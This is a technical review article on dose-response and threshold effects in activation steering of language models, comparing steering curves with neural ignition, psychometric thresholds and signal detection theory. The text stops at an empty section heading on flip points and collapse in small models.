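# Threshold and dose-response effects in activation steering of language models

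## What steering is, and how its dose and response are measured

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. An engineer finds a direction in the space of activations that is associated with some behaviour, such as refusing requests or flattering the user, and adds a multiple of that direction to the model's activations. The weights, which are the billions of numbers set by training, don't change. Steering therefore takes much less computation than retraining, and an operator can switch it off between sentences.

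The size of the multiple is the dose, or steering strength. If the dose is too small, the behaviour does not appear, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, note that people still choose the dose largely by rule of thumb. Choosing it is difficult partly because researchers measure the dose in different units and the response in different ways, so similar-looking curves from two papers may mean different things.

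### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that many steering experiments use, each vector has 4,096 numbers. It can also be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space.

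Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Each part computes a new vector and adds it to the one already there. The running total at each position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream, so editing it changes what the model does, as *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering several values at once, points out. "Activation" is the general word for such an internal vector computed from a particular input.

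After the last layer the model rescales the vector and compares it with one stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The comparison gives each token a score, its logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so raising every logit by 3 leaves them unchanged. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token.

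### The steering operation

Steering acts on the residual stream at a chosen layer:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual vector at one token position, v is the steering vector and α is the dose. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

The vector v is usually the difference between two average activations. To steer towards safe handling of computer code, for instance, Taimeskhanov and colleagues would run a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious ones through the model, average each set's activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. Whatever the two sets have in common should cancel. In their experiments, each set contained 500 generated texts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) instead used multiple-choice questions and took the difference at the answer letter. They shuffled which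 letter represented the trait so that v would not simply encode the difference between "A" and "B".

The cancelling is often incomplete. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately drew about 90% of their examples from one cluster of topics. A variant of the mean-difference vector then pointed mostly along the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 would be the same direction), and its steering score fell by 46%. Much of any dose of such a vector therefore steers the model toward the topic instead of the intended behaviour.

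The other common source of v is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations out of a large stock of learned directions, using only a few at a time. On the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, the company's researchers wrote the reconstruction as

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

where b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction that belongs to the i-th latent and fᵢ is how active that latent is. Many latents respond to one recognisable concept, and to steer with a latent one takes its dᵢ as v. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, did this for latents linked to refusal, choosing them from dictionaries of 16,384 to 131,072.

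### Units of dose

Published ranges of α show that its value means little on its own. Tan and colleagues varied it from −1.5 to 1.5. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, went from 1 to 20, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues went up to 200, although all three used mean differences. Xenos and colleagues never exceeded 1.

One reason is that researchers set the length of v differently. Some keep the length of the raw mean difference, which depends on the data, while others rescale v to length 1. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) rescaled the vectors for seven behaviours to their average length at each layer. In its SAE work, the Anthropic team first rescaled all activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, this makes the typical length 64, regardless of the original length in the model.

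The relative size of a dose also depends on the length of h, which grows with depth because every layer adds to the stream. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that this growth is exponential, at rates that differ even between models of one family. If h has a length of 100 at one layer and 200 at a deeper one, a direction of length 1 with α = 20 adds a vector 20% as long as h at the first layer and 10% as long at the second. Khan and colleagues tried the same set of doses at two layers of a small Gemma model. At layer 20, 12 of 100 latents failed to produce the required rise in refusals at any dose, compared with 27 of 100 at layer 22. Longer activations at layer 22 may be part of the reason.

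The layer also matters because it determines how much computation remains to incorporate or undo the steering. Raj found the largest effects roughly a third to a half of the way through two Llama models and a Mistral model, and about two thirds of the way through Qwen2.5.

The choice of token positions is the easiest to overlook. Tan and colleagues added the vector only at the last position, Taimeskhanov and colleagues added it at every position of the prompt, and Raj added it from the start of the answer onwards. Because attention carries information from all earlier positions, adding a vector at three hundred positions is a much larger intervention than adding it at one.

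Relative dose deals with the two lengths. It is the length of the added vector divided by the usual length of the activation, or in Raj's notation

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and r is the average length of h at that layer without steering. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related steering in a model that handles images and text, supplies real figures. Activations at the steered layers had lengths of about 244 to 391, and the steering directions had lengths of 33 to 59. If α = 1 means "add the direction as it is", the relative dose is about 0.14. If α = 1 means "add a push as long as the activation", it is 1, some seven times as much. Both conventions are in use.

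Suppose v is perpendicular to h, as two arbitrary directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly are. Then h and the added vector form the two shorter sides of a right triangle, so steering turns the activation by arctan(η) and multiplies its length by √(1 + η²).

| Relative dose | Angle turned | New length (old length = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 1.12 |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 |
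| 2 | 63° | 2.24 |
| 5 | 79° | 5.10 |

The angle is the more informative column, because each part of a layer rescales its copy of the residual vector to a standard size before using it, which removes most of the information about length but keeps the direction. Equal steps in α therefore turn the activation by unequal amounts. Going from a relative dose of 0 to 1 turns it by 45 degrees, going from 1 to 2 adds 18, and going from 4 to 5 adds less than 3. Because the activation turns fastest at the very start, the geometry of adding a vector at right angles does not explain a steering curve that begins with a flat stretch. The cause must lie in what later layers do with the turned activation, or in how the experimenter measures the output.

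Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, work out the general case, in which v need not be at right angles to h. Write c for the cosine of the angle between h and v before steering, and γ for the cosine one wants afterwards. For a v of length 1, a token whose activation has length r then needs

α = r · ( γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c )

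A token that starts slightly aligned with v (c = 0.2) needs a relative dose of 0.37 to reach γ = 0.5, while one that starts slightly opposed (c = −0.2) needs 0.77, about twice as much. A single α therefore rotates different tokens in the same sentence by different amounts.

Their experiments on seven models support the view that an activation's direction carries its meaning. Simple classifiers could detect sentiment, toxicity or truthfulness about as well after the researchers had set every activation to the same length, while classifiers given only the length did little better than chance. However, with the angle held fixed at a strong setting (γ = 0.7), making the activation 20% longer improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly changed the steering effect. Ordinary steering changes angle and length together, so varying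 α alone cannot separate their effects.

Relative dose is an average, and how well it describes individual tokens depends on which tokens are included. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, past the first three layers, the lengths of last-token activations within a layer typically differ from their mean by less than 9% in its four main models. Aparin and Gaintseva found a spread of 11% to 21% across generated tokens in instruction-tuned models, but of 100% to 479% across all the tokens of a prompt, largely because the first token in Llama and Qwen models has an abnormally long activation. A fixed vector hardly changes that activation. Xenos and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying the push at each token by the length of that token's activation, so that α is the relative dose at every token.

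Measuring dose in raw units can produce misleading trends. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered Qwen3 models of different sizes with the same raw coefficient. The effect rose steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which suggested that larger models were easier to steer. But the coefficient shifted activations by 0.12 to 0.27 of their length, depending on the model, with no consistent relation to model size. When the researchers set doses relative to activation length and chose the layer and dose on separate data, the trend was no longer statistically detectable, though a moderate rise remained possible. The trend also disappeared when they kept the raw units but changed the response measure, so units were only part of the problem.

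### Measuring the response

The logit difference is the measure closest to the network's internal computation. Tan and colleagues took the logit of the answer that shows the trait and subtracted the logit of the answer that does not. The result is continuous and unbounded, and they expected it to follow the activations more linearly than a probability would. They fitted a line to the values at seven doses and used its slope as a score for "steerability". The slope is a convenient summary, but it can't be used to find thresholds, because a line fitted to a sudden step also has a slope.

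Raj put the same two logits through a softmax to get the probability of the trait-showing answer. This probability is also continuous, but it is bounded between 0 and 1 and follows an S-shaped logistic curve even where the logit difference rises linearly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tracked the probabilities of single next tokens across the whole vocabulary. They measured damage to the model by cross-entropy, the average of −log p over a million tokens of ordinary text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Cross-entropy is continuous, and perplexity is its exponential.

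Many measures of generated text score each result as yes or no. Khan and colleagues searched each reply for refusal wording and averaged the results over 100 prompts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had a second language model judge whether the concept was present in 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every dose. Benchmark accuracy is also this kind of measure, because each exam answer is either right or wrong. The averages move smoothly between 0 and 100%, but an average of 50% could mean that every prompt brings out the trait half the time, or that half the prompts always bring it out. Sampling can also hide a real change, because the probability of concept words may rise greatly from a tiny value before any of them appears in a few hundred replies.

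A last group of measures has a judge model grade the text. These are graded scales, some of them very coarse:

- Xenos and colleagues used 0, 1 or 2 for concept, fluency and relevance on one benchmark, combined so that a zero on any of them makes the total zero, and 0 to 100 for emotions, with 25 for "faint" and 75 for "strong".
- Raj used 0 to 4.
- Bas and Novak scored trait, coherence and relevance separately from 0 to 100, weighting the possible scores by the probability the judge gave to each.

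Judges' scores differ from human ratings, and more on some questions than on others. Xenos and colleagues asked 23 human raters to grade 296 texts. The rank correlation between the human and judge scores was 0.55 for the presence of the concept and only 0.19 for fluency. The raters gave 77% of the texts full marks for fluency, while the judge gave most of them the middle score.

The same dose can appear to have different effects depending on how the response is measured. Raj selected doses that pushed multiple-choice answers in the intended direction, then applied them while the models wrote freely. The judged score for flattery changed as expected, from 1.35 under negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. For hallucination, however, both the positive and the negative dose raised the score, from 1.86 to about 2.08.

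Researchers choose some thresholds themselves. Khan and colleagues defined the onset dose as the smallest tested α that raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Any curve that rises far enough has an onset by this definition, even a straight line, and the onset can only be one of the tested values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20). Their keyword search also caught only 57.5% of refusals, so the true onsets are probably lower than the reported ones.

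A threshold in the stronger sense would be visible in the shape of the response itself, with the dose measured relative to the activation, and it would appear on more than one kind of scale. Neuroscientists report something similar in the brain, called ignition, when a stimulus becomes conscious. For a steered language model, the question is whether there is a dose below which almost nothing happens and above which steering affects the whole model.

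## Ignition and other kinds of threshold in the brain

Neuroscientists and psychologists use the word "threshold" for at least four things: the voltage at which a single neuron fires, a point on a graph of someone's performance, a rule an observer follows when answering, and ignition, an event that spreads through much of the brain. All four can produce a curve that starts flat and then climbs steeply. To find out whether steering has anything like ignition, we need to know what else would produce that curve.

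### The firing of a neuron

The inside of a resting neuron is at about −70 millivolts relative to the fluid around it. Signals from other neurons push this voltage up or down, and a small rise fades within milliseconds. But if the voltage reaches roughly −55 millivolts, sodium channels in the cell's membrane open. Positively charged sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more channels. The voltage rises to around +30 millivolts within about a millisecond, and then potassium channels open and bring it down again. This pulse, or spike, is nearly the same size however strong the input was, but a stronger input makes the neuron fire more often.

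Positive feedback makes a single neuron's firing all-or-none, but the total activity of a large group of neurons can still rise quite smoothly as a stimulus grows. Neurons differ in their thresholds and in the input they receive, so a stronger stimulus makes more of them fire.

### Points on a psychometric curve

A psychometric curve plots how often a person or an animal gives a certain response against the strength of the stimulus. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) reports such curves for rhesus monkeys. The monkeys watched a screen on which some percentage of the dots moved together in one direction while the rest jumped about at random, then looked at one of two lights to report the direction. They were right about half the time when very few dots moved together and nearly always right when many did. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve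 to the results and defined the threshold as the percentage of dots moving together at which a monkey answered correctly on 82% of trials. In one session, the threshold was 6.1%.

A threshold set at 82% is a convention for summarising a curve, and nothing special happens at that level. Other researchers choose the steepest point of the curve, or the point at which the response has covered a tenth of its range. The onset dose that Khan and colleagues defined by a 10-point rise in refusals is a similar convention.

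The monkey experiment also shows how a curve of this shape can arise without any jump. Newsome and colleagues recorded a neuron that fires more for motion in one direction than in the other. Its spike counts for the two directions hardly overlapped when 12.8% of the dots moved together, and were indistinguishable when 0.8% did. The researchers then calculated how accurately an imaginary observer could judge the direction by comparing this neuron with a twin that prefers the opposite direction and choosing whichever fired more. The overlap between the two spreads of spike counts was enough to make the observer's accuracy follow an S-shaped curve too, with a threshold of 4.4%, slightly better than the monkey's.

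### The criterion in signal detection theory

Signal detection theory makes this idea general. It treats each trial as producing an internal response x that varies at random. With no stimulus, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A stimulus shifts the mean to d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how well the observer can tell stimulus from noise. The observer answers "yes, I noticed it" whenever x exceeds a criterion k. Write Φ(y) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below y. The rate of hits, H, and the rate of false alarms, F, are then

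H = Φ(d′ − k)  F = Φ(−k)

and an experimenter can recover both hidden quantities from the answers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  k = −z(F)

where z is the inverse of Φ. (Many authors measure the criterion from the midpoint between the two distributions instead, as c = k − d′/2.) An observer with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a d′ of 1. So does one with 31% hits and 7% false alarms. Their sensitivity is the same, but the second observer is more cautious.

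Now suppose that d′ grows in exact proportion to the strength of the stimulus. The share of "yes" answers depends on the criterion like this:

| Stimulus strength (d′) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 98% | 84% |

The cautious observer with k = 3 almost never reports a stimulus of strength 1 and usually reports one of strength 4. This looks like a threshold, although the internal signal grows linearly with stimulus strength. An experimenter could move the 50% point from 3 to 1 by paying the observer more for hits or by removing the fine for false alarms.

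John Swets, a psychologist who helped establish signal detection theory, examined the idea of a threshold that noise alone never crosses in *Is There a Sensory Threshold?* (1961). If the senses had such a threshold, a stimulus below it would give the observer no information, and any "yes" to it would be a guess. Hits and false alarms should then rise together along a straight line as observers guess more often, and an observer who picks the wrong one of four time intervals should do no better than chance on a second pick. Instead, hits and false alarms traced a curve, as signal detection theory predicts, and second picks were right more often than the one time in three expected from guessing. Swets did not rule out every threshold, since one so low that noise often crosses it would fit much of the same data, but he showed that "yes" answers alone can't reveal one.

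In signal detection theory, then, the only all-or-none step is the answer itself. Everything before the answer is a matter of degree.

### Ignition in the global neuronal workspace

Global neuronal workspace theory puts an all-or-none step, called ignition, earlier, in the spread of information through the brain. Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache developed the theory from an idea of the psychologist Bernard Baars. They propose that many specialised circuits work in parallel and without awareness, for instance on recognising faces or keeping one's balance. The workspace is a network of neurons with long connections, densest in the prefrontal, parietal and higher temporal cortex. It can take up the result of one circuit and broadcast it to all the others, including those that produce speech. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache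 (2026) hold that being conscious of something means that the information has entered this workspace. Consciousness here means access, the ability to report information and use it flexibly. Dehaene and Naccache judge that ignition has not yet been fully demonstrated in Claude, a language model.

Ignition is the event by which information enters consciousness. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, attribute it to loops between brain areas. A stimulus first sends a wave of activity forward from the sensory areas. Later areas send signals back that strengthen the earlier activity, which then drives the later areas harder. If the loops return more activity than the network loses, activity climbs to a high level in many distant areas at once and stays there for a while. If they return less, the wave passes through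 a few areas and dies away.

The simulations behind the theory contain many model neurons, but one equation is enough to show the principle. Let x be the activity of a network, and let it change at the rate

dx/dt = −x + w · x² / (1 + x²)

The first term is decay. The second is feedback of strength w, which is weak at low activity, rises steeply and then levels off. With w = 2.5, the network has two stable levels, x = 0 and x = 2, and a tipping point between them at x = 0.5. If a brief stimulus raises x to 0.6, x climbs to 2 and stays there after the stimulus ends, but if the stimulus raises x only to 0.4, x falls back to 0. With w = 1, there is no tipping point, and x falls back to 0 after any stimulus. The model network therefore needs strong feedback as well as a strong stimulus to ignite. In the brain, random variation adds to the effect of each stimulus, so a stimulus that brings activity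 close to the tipping point ignites the network only some of the time.

Ignition also depends on competition, because the workspace has room for very little at a time and whatever occupies it keeps other contents out. Dehaene and Naccache use this to explain why people who are busy with one task can overlook a person in a gorilla suit, and why someone doing two tasks in quick succession may become aware of the second stimulus only after a delay of hundreds of milliseconds. The ignition threshold for a stimulus therefore varies with how busy the workspace is, so a sound that would ignite an idle workspace may fail to ignite a busy one.

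### Masked digits

Del Cul and colleagues tested the theory with stimuli on the border of visibility. They showed twelve people a digit for 16 milliseconds, then surrounded its position with letters that acted as a mask, disrupting the brain's processing of the digit. The mask began 16, 33, 50, 66, 83 or 100 milliseconds after the digit, and on some trials there was no digit. After each of 592 trials, each participant had to decide whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, then rate how clearly they had seen it by moving a cursor along a scale with 21 positions.

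The ratings fell into two clusters, one at "not seen" and one at the top of the scale. The researchers counted a digit as seen if its rating was above 25% of the scale. When there was no digit, 0.3% of ratings were that high, compared with 97.4% at the longest delay. Most of the change happened between 33 and 66 milliseconds, and the curve was steepest at 43.9 milliseconds on average. The curve for correct answers about the digit's size was steepest at 40.8 milliseconds.

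Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded several voltage waves. Two early waves were about the same size at every delay. Others grew with the delay, quickly at first and then slowly. Only the P3, which began about 270 milliseconds after the digit, grew most steeply between delays of 33 and 66 milliseconds, as the reports did. It was also the only wave that differed between seen and unseen digits at the same delay, 50 milliseconds. The researchers estimated where the signals came from and found that, after about 300 milliseconds, activity increased suddenly in frontal, parietal and temporal areas on both sides of the brain and returned in the visual areas that had responded first.

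The brain still processed digits below the threshold. At delays of 50 and 66 milliseconds, participants did better than chance at judging the size of digits they said they hadn't seen. Unseen digits at 50 milliseconds also produced a small P3. The flat part of the curve therefore reflects what people reported more than what their brains did. Del Cul and colleagues acknowledge that the P3 result could be a false positive, since their statistics were only weakly significant and they had compared many waves. They think this is unlikely because two separate analyses agreed.

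Scalp electrodes locate brain activity poorly. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues, 2009) instead used recordings from electrodes inside the brains of ten patients, who watched words flash up with or without a mask. Masked words also activated many areas of the cortex, mostly within 300 milliseconds, but without coordinated activity between distant areas. A signal can evidently reach many areas without the brain using it in a coordinated way.

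### Vowels in noise

An S-shaped average has a further weakness as evidence, which Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) pointed out and tried to fix in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*. The average response can rise steeply because every trial gives a somewhat larger response than before, or because more and more trials jump from a low state to a high one, and the two curves may look identical. The spread of individual trials can distinguish them. It need not change much if all the responses rise together, but if trials jump, it is largest near the threshold, where some trials are low and others high, and small well above or below it.

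Twenty people listened to two French vowels, each lasting 200 milliseconds, in continuous noise. The vowels came at five levels, from 13 to 5 decibels below the noise, and some trials contained only noise. Each session had 160 trials of each kind. In one session, the participants named the vowel and rated how well they had heard it on an 11-point scale. In the other, on a different day, they heard the same sounds but had no task involving them.

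The ratings were bimodal near the threshold, with one cluster around zero and another above the middle of the scale. Every participant's ratings varied most at intermediate sound levels. To analyse the brain recordings, Sergent and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the loudest vowels from noise and used its output as a single score for each trial. Before about 200 milliseconds, the average score already rose nonlinearly with loudness, but the spread of scores stayed flat or grew slightly, so there was no sign of two states. From about 250 milliseconds, the spread was greatest near the threshold. In a statistical comparison with a smooth model, the two-state model had a probability above 95% for most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds.

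Trials on which people heard nothing provide a sharper test. If signal detection theory describes both the brain activity and the answers, a louder vowel should produce more activity even on those trials. If ignition is all-or-none, activity on unheard trials should stay at the level of noise alone, however loud the vowel was. The recordings between 300 and 400 milliseconds matched the all-or-none prediction (p = 0.011 for the difference between heard and unheard trials in the slope of activity against loudness).

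The peak in spread also appeared when participants had no task, at slightly louder levels. This suggests that the two states did not come from having to answer, which itself divides trials in two. At random moments in the no-task session, the experimenters asked participants what was on their minds. The two-state model, fitted to the brain activity alone, predicted whether they would say "the sound".

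Van Rooyen (2026) reanalyzed the published data in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* and again found strong support for two states, starting at 315 milliseconds, although some individual time windows gave different results. Van Rooyen also warns that the test can mislead in other experiments if they mix items with different thresholds. At any one strength, some items will be above their thresholds and others below, so the responses will look like two states even if every item responds smoothly.

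The same vowel can ignite the brain on one trial and not on the next, and part of the reason seems to be the state the brain is already in. Morton et al. (2024) found that behavioural state and activity across the layers of the cortex differed between correct and incorrect trials at threshold. *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception* (2017) describes a similar dependence for slow activity across large parts of the cortex. The activity followed the same path despite small differences in its starting state, but large differences could switch it to another path.

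### Stimulating neurons directly

A faint vowel reaches the cortex through the ear and several relay stations. Steering is more like stimulating the cortex with an electrode, because it changes internal activity directly rather than through the input. Newsome and colleagues stimulated the middle temporal area in the monkeys that judged moving dots. More than 90% of neurons in this area respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion, and neighbouring neurons respond most strongly to similar directions. On half of the trials, the experimenters passed 10-microampere pulses through a small cluster of neurons, 200 times a second, while the dots were on the screen. The monkeys' judgements shifted towards the direction that the cluster responded to most strongly.

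*Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such experiments, calls the result of this work, which Salzman led, a perceptual shift. The term fits the form of the effect. If s is the strength of the motion, with negative values for the opposite direction, and σ is the spread of the monkey's internal noise, stimulation adds a constant b:

P(preferred direction) = Φ((s + b) / σ)

Stimulation shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its shape. In *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* (2013), monkeys judged rotating cylinders, and the shift b was about two thirds of σ in one monkey. A shift of that size changes an evenly balanced choice from 50% to about 75%. Stimulation here acts like extra evidence added to what is on the screen, and the result can be explained without a threshold. A steering vector that raised the log-odds of an answer by a fixed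 amount would behave similarly.

Two later experiments tested how many neurons it takes for an animal to notice or recognise a stimulus when there is nothing to see or feel. Both used a laser aimed at chosen neurons in mice with a gene that makes neurons fire under light.

Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, worked in the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. They trained mice to lick a spout whenever they detected the stimulation, and then aimed at between 5 and 200 neurons, slightly under half of which responded. Detection followed a steep S-shaped curve:

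| Share of the detection curve's range | Neurons activated |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 14 |
| 50% | about 22 |
| 90% | about 37 |

These are averages over 11 sessions with six mice. Near the middle of the curve, each additional neuron raised the probability of a lick by about 5 percentage points. When the researchers pooled the sessions into one curve, the increase fell to 3 points, because combining sessions with different thresholds makes the curve less steep. Pooling many prompts or many models could flatten a steering curve in the same way.

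Dalgleish and colleagues did not see local ignition, in which activity takes hold among neighbouring neurons once enough neurons are active. As they activated more neurons with a laser, the proportion of other neurons that became more active did not reliably increase, while the proportion that the network suppressed did. The balance between the two stayed close to its normal level. The number of neurons the laser had activated predicted the mice's licking well, but the activity of the surrounding neurons did not. The mice therefore had a steep detection curve without any local amplification, though amplification may have happened in parts of the brain the microscope did not cover.

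Marshel, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, used a laser to stimulate neurons in the mouse visual cortex that respond to either vertical or horizontal stripes. Mice that had learned to lick for one pattern and not the other were correct 89% of the time when the screen was blank and the matching neurons were stimulated, compared with 91% when they saw real stripes. The stimulation also activated other neurons with the same preference. When about 20 neurons were stimulated, a classifier could identify the pattern nearly every time from the activity of the unstimulated neurons alone. The two most sensitive mice could distinguish the patterns when only two neurons were stimulated in layer 5, a deep layer that sends signals out of the cortex.

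Marshel and colleagues conclude that stimulating a critical number of neurons triggers amplification in the network. In their theoretical model, stimulating on the order of √N neurons in a group of N is enough to activate a large share of the rest. The measurements are better evidence that activity spreads than that a critical number exists. The share of matching neurons that became active rose with the number stimulated, and classifier accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so it would plateau even if the underlying activity kept growing smoothly.

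The two experiments may have produced different results because the researchers chose neurons differently. Marshel and colleagues chose cells that normally work together, while Dalgleish and colleagues chose cells by how well they had taken up the gene. The number of neurons stimulated may also matter. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025) reports that the visual cortex's internal circuits have opposite effects on the rest of the network depending on how many neurons the experimenter activates.

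Thresholds for direct stimulation also fall with practice. According to *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks*, monkeys that practised detecting a current in the visual cortex needed about 50 microamperes at first and about 5 after a few thousand trials. Some dose-response curves have hardly any threshold. In *Optoception* (2022), mice's detection improved gradually as the number of light pulses increased from 1 to 20, and in some brain regions they could detect a single pulse.

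### The dispute over the theory

Most of the theory's critics accept that brain activity changes around the threshold of perception, but they disagree about where the important change happens and whether it is part of perceiving or only of reporting. Victor Lamme and others hold that loops within the visual areas at the back of the brain are enough for conscious vision, without a brain-wide workspace. Del Cul and colleagues count the late frontal activity they recorded as evidence against this view, but their participants had to report on every trial, so the activity could reflect reporting.

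The results from the vowel experiment's session without a task went partly against the workspace theory. The P3 (also known as the P300), which the theory's proponents had treated as a signature of conscious access, disappeared when there was nothing to report. Other late activity remained, and Sergent and colleagues found the two states in it. They propose that a "global playground" of areas shares information even when no task requires it, and becomes a workspace when one does. However, they can't rule out that the activity they located in the frontal lobes during this session came from the temporal lobes, so their evidence for two states is stronger than their evidence that the activity spreads widely across the brain.

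The largest test so far was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on what each theory predicts. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) compared the workspace theory with integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's parts act on one another and predicts that its basis in the brain is mainly at the back of the cortex. The Cogitate Consortium, which ran the study, recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

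The results challenged two predictions of the workspace theory. Its supporters had expected a second ignition in the prefrontal cortex when a picture disappeared, because the contents of the workspace would then have to change, but this generally did not happen. They had also expected the prefrontal cortex to represent what people were seeing. It carried information about the picture's category, but little about some other plainly visible features, such as orientation. The results also challenged a central prediction of integrated information theory, that areas at the back of the brain would show lasting synchrony.

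The experiment weakens the claim that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person is aware of, though a defender of the workspace theory might reply that people don't necessarily attend to the moment a picture vanishes. It doesn't change the evidence for two states, because all the pictures were easy to see and neither side registered a prediction about stimuli near the threshold.

### Five marks of ignition

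Whatever becomes of the theory as an account of consciousness, ignition is a definite pattern, and one can look for it in any system that takes a push of adjustable size. It has five marks:

- A flat region is a range of doses above zero in which the response is indistinguishable from the response at zero.
- A steep rise means that most of the effect arrives within a narrow range of doses. A simple measure is the dose that gives 90% of the effect divided by the dose that gives 10%. The ratio is 9 for a straight line through zero and 1 for a perfect step. For the mice of Dalgleish and colleagues it was about 2.6.
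- Two states at the threshold means that responses to one fixed dose are bimodal: they cluster around two values, with few in between. Raising the dose moves responses from the lower cluster to the upper one.
- Wide reach means that many different processes can use the same information at once, including processes that have nothing to do with the task at hand.
- Persistence means that the response outlasts the push. In the brain this is a matter of several hundred milliseconds. A stronger form is hysteresis, in which the system leaves the high state at a lower dose than it took to enter it.

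Each mark of ignition can occur without the others. In signal detection theory, a cautious observer's detection rate stays flat and then rises steeply, even though the internal responses form a single distribution that shifts smoothly. A single neuron either fires or doesn't, but its spike lasts only about a millisecond. Masked words activate many areas of the cortex, but this activity fades.

A steep curve alone therefore does not show that there are two states, that the effect is widespread, or that it persists. Showing two states requires looking at individual responses at a single dose near the threshold. Showing a widespread effect requires testing several unrelated tasks under the same intervention, and showing persistence requires measuring after the intervention has ended.

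## Onset, working range and collapse in measured steering curves

The first two marks of ignition, a flat region and a steep rise, are features of the dose-response curve. Several groups have measured this curve by steering a model at a series of doses and scoring its output, mostly to find a usable dose. At low doses the text usually looks unsteered. From the onset dose it shows the intended trait, and from the collapse dose it becomes repetitive, incoherent or unrelated to the prompt. The working range lies between these two doses. But the published curves differ a good deal in shape, and some are almost straight.

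### A narrow working range

In May 2024 Anthropic briefly put online a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in nearly every conversation, because engineers were holding one SAE latent at a high value. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to reproduce this behaviour in the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a latent for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15. Louapre added the latent's direction, scaled to length 1, at every token position, with doses from 0 to about 14. At each dose the model answered 50 prompts, and a judge model gave every answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and fluency.

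Below a dose of 5, the concept score was zero and the scores for instruction following and fluency stayed near those of the unsteered model. Between 5 and 10, the concept score rose while the other two dropped abruptly, which Louapre called a "threshold effect". At higher doses the concept score fell because the model wrote strings such as "E E E E". The best compromise was a dose of 8.5, with average scores of about 0.75 for the concept, 1.5 for instruction following and 1.0 for fluency.

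Activations at layer 15 of this model have a typical length of about 15. As a fraction of that length, onset came at about 0.33, the best dose was 0.57, and collapse began at about 0.67. The collapse dose was only twice the onset dose, and text quality was already falling between them.

The working range differed between prompts. When Louapre asked "Who are you?", a dose of 8 made the model describe itself as a large metal structure, and a dose of 11 produced gibberish. With a request for business ideas, a dose of 8 had no obvious effect, and a dose of 11 clearly brought in the Eiffel Tower. Averaging over 50 such prompts can flatten the curve, as pooling sessions did for the mice.

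The collapse dose also depends on the sampling settings, which control how the model picks tokens. Louapre later held the latent at a fixed value instead of adding to it, lowered the temperature (which controls how random the choice is) from 1.0 to 0.5, and applied a mild penalty to tokens that had already appeared. The two sampling changes reduced repetition and made the text more fluent without lowering the concept score. Part of what looks like damage from steering can therefore come from the sampling settings, and two laboratories with different settings could find different collapse doses for the same model and vector.

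### Flip points and collapse in small models

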